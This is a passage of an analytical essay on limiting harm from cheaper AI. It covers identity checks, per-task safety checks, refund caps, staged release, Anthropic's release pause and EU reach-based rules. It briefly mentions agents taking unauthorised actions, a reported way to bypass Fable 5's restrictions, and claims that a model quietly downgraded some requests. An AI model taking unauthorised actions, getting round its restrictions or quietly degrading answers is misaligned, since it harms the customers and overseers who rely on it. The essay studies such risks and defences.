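
An identity check can add a cost to misuse that cheaper tokens don't remove. Suppose a false identity costs a fraudster $50 and the supplier closes the account after ten attempts, so the check adds $5 to each attempt. If an attempt cost $10 before the check, including $8 for AI, a tenfold cut in the price of AI would lower the cost to $2.80 without the check and $7.80 with it. An honest customer proves their identity once and can then make thousands of requests, so the check adds little to the cost of each one.

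But limits on who may use a model can be blunt. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic first launched Fable 5, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both models, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports. The company said the government apparently believed it knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's restrictions. Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone intends harm, so a ban like this blocks much legitimate use for each misuse attempt it prevents.

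Identity checks also fail when a criminal uses someone else's verified account, as many did in autumn 2026. These checks work best for a few sensitive capabilities, such as finding software flaws, where suppliers have the resources to watch accounts closely.

### Spending part of the saving on checks

When AI gets cheaper, companies can spend part of the saving on making each task safer. In the example below, the price of a task starts at $1 and falls by a factor of 5.3, saving 81 cents. Each automatic check costs 10 cents and prevents half of the remaining harm. Customers pay for the checks, the elasticity is 0.5, and exposure starts at 100. In the last column, the checks overlap, so each one after the first prevents only a quarter of the remaining harm.

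| Checks per task | Share of saving spent | Exposure, no demand shift | Exposure, threefold demand shift | Threefold demand shift, overlapping checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 230 | 691 | 691 |
| 1 | 12% | 93 | 279 | 279 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 120 | 180 |
| 3 | 37% | 18 | 54 | 121 |
| 4 | 49% | 8 | 24 | 82 |

If cheaper AI is the only cause of growth in use, spending an eighth of the saving on checks keeps exposure from rising. If demand also triples for other reasons, it takes more than a third of the saving, or about half if the checks overlap. Besides reducing exposure directly, the checks raise the price of a task, which slows the growth in use.

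Since the cost of checking grows with the number of tasks, as *The Headless Firm* argues, companies have to fund checks per task instead of from a fixed safety budget. Most checks also have to be automatic, because staff time costs too much.

Competition discourages this spending. A company that runs three checks has to charge 49 cents for a task that a careless rival sells for 19 cents. If customers can't see the difference in safety, companies will probably pay for enough checks only if liability or regulation forces them to.

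Checks can also obstruct legitimate work. Fable 5 came with separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and stop the main model from answering. They focus on hacking, biology research and attempts to copy the model, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its approach after critics objected that it was quietly downgrading some requests. Customers can challenge a mistaken refusal only if they know about it.

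### Limiting the damage from a failure

A company can also accept that some tasks will fail and limit the loss from each failure. If an agent's mistaken refunds average $500, requiring a person to approve refunds above $100 cuts the average loss from mistaken refunds made without approval by at least 80%. But an agent that repeats a $100 mistake a thousand times still loses $100,000.

A daily limit solves that problem. If all the company's agents together can refund at most $1,000 a day without approval, their unapproved losses can't exceed $1,000 a day, no matter how many tasks they run or how many fail at once. Few other measures keep working however much use grows. But honest customers have to wait for refunds on busy days, and no such limit exists for harms like a leaked medical record.

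### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users first and expands access as evidence of its safety accumulates. Suppose a model has a flaw that harms someone once in 10,000 tasks. A month-long trial at 10,000 tasks a day would produce about 30 harmful events, enough to reveal the flaw. Immediately releasing the model at a million tasks a day would produce about 3,000 harmful events in the same period.

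OpenAI tried staged release with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It withheld the full model in February over concerns about misuse, released larger and larger versions from May, and published the full model in November. The Decoder reports that the feared harms never happened, probably in part because alternatives were already available. The case is weak evidence that staged release works, since the model may have been harmless all along.

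The practice has since become more common. Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept that class of models from the public until June. OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Releasing a model to selected partners first is a good way to find accidents but not misuse, because the partners are unlikely to include criminals. Staged release also works only while the company can withdraw the model, which it can't do after publishing the parameters.

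### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Anthropic limited the use of new frontier models, its most advanced, by pausing their general release until its filters for detecting misuse failed less often. Amodei, who disclosed the pause, wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks, which some coverage confused with the release pause.

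The break-even rule gives a test for when to end such a pause. Suppose a new model would make misuse attempts twice as harmful and attract 50% more of them. Exposure would triple, so the share of attempts that get past the filters would have to fall by two-thirds before release. Amodei's standard depends on how capable a model is, while a standard based on exposure would also depend on how many people were likely to misuse it.

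The pause prevents new exposure, but people can still use and misuse the models already on sale. It is also expensive because it delays launches. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose on the day. That suggests investors weren't alarmed, although one day's share price is weak evidence of what the pause will cost.

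Rivals may supply the capabilities that one company withholds. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices spread because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic, though this is his own account of his company's influence. If competitors don't adopt these practices, Anthropic's customers can buy similar capabilities elsewhere.

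### Standards per use and targets for totals

A safety standard usually limits a product's failure rate, so the total harm it permits grows with use. A limit on the total number of harmful events requires the failure rate to fall as use grows. For example, a limit of ten events allows one failure in 100,000 tasks when there are a million tasks, but only one in a million when there are ten million.

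Targets for the total number of harmful events are harder to apply when there are many suppliers. Suppose one company handles nine million tasks and another handles one million, and each is allowed five harmful events. The larger company can fail at most once in every 1.8 million tasks, while the smaller one can fail once in every 200,000. If the stricter limit makes the larger company turn customers away, those customers may go to a more dangerous supplier. Counts also vary by chance, so a company that expects ten events a year will often have seven or thirteen. Penalties based on these counts also give companies a reason to hide events.

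A practical compromise is a per-use standard that regulators tighten as total use grows. They would divide the total harm they are willing to accept by the expected number of tasks and apply the resulting rate to every supplier. This avoids favouring small suppliers, and regulators can test whether systems meet the rate without waiting for accidents.

### EU laws that count users

EU law already imposes extra duties on widely used AI. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider the number of registered end-users when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

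*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), proposes that suppliers above a certain size report each month how many people directly used each model. Once a model had perhaps millions of users, its reach would count in assessing its risk. The study focuses mainly on bias, since a slight political slant hardly matters in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. It rates such harms as less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certain to be happening already.

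Counting users works less well for agents, because someone who runs 100 agents counts once. A business that builds its own product on a model may also count as one user while serving thousands of people. Röttger and colleagues would fix the second problem by having that business report its users too, but they leave out people who run models privately.

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, sets its threshold for designation at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce risks including harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

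The designation covers ChatGPT as a search engine, and its 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its audience. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the duties may also apply to the chat function as a "related system", but this is unsettled.

Both laws use reach to decide who has extra duties, but neither threshold lowers the permitted harm per use as use grows further. A service with 150 million users is in the same tier as one with 45 million.

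### Open-weight and foreign models

Limits lose much of their effect when users can switch to models without them. Suppose a supplier's new limits stop 50 of 100 misuse attempts, but 30 of those 50 are made on open-weight models instead, where each does 20% more harm because nobody filters the requests. Total harm falls by 14%, compared with 50% if nobody had switched.

Foreign suppliers pose the same problem. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. An American limit on a new capability may therefore delay it by less than a year. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligent AI safe needs a slowdown of many years, which probably requires an international agreement.

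A delay of several months still helps if people use it to fix software flaws or improve filters. Measures that protect potential victims don't depend on which model the attacker uses, so they keep working after the delay ends.

### Measures for the three worked cases

For replies to people in crisis, the best measure is a per-use standard that the supplier checks against real conversations, because limiting use could cut some people off from the only help they would seek. In the central estimate, total exposure had already fallen from 100 to 54. At the pessimistic end of the range it had risen to 121, but a further 17% fall in harm per conversation would bring it back to about 100. The largest gap in the estimate is how fast crisis conversations are growing. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data on systemic risks, so they could ask for this figure if the Act's duties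 cover the chat function.

Unauthorised actions by agents require automatic checks and limits on what agents can do. To bring the central estimate of exposure down from 188 to 100, harm per task must fall by a further 47%. One check that halves the remaining harm would be enough, but three such checks would be needed at the top of the range (500). Strict liability suits this case because the companies that deploy agents are usually identifiable and can pay. Staged release adds protection against flaws shared by many copies of an agent.

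Taxes and liability do little against bulk fraud, because fraudsters hide and often use stolen accounts. Identity checks are more promising. In the central estimate, a check that added 41% of the original cost to each attempt would cancel the effect of cheaper AI and lower exposure from 202 to 120. If half of the attempts avoided the check through stolen accounts or open-weight models, exposure would fall only to 161. Banks can act against those attempts too by delaying large payments to new recipients, which gives victims time to notice the fraud before the money is gone.
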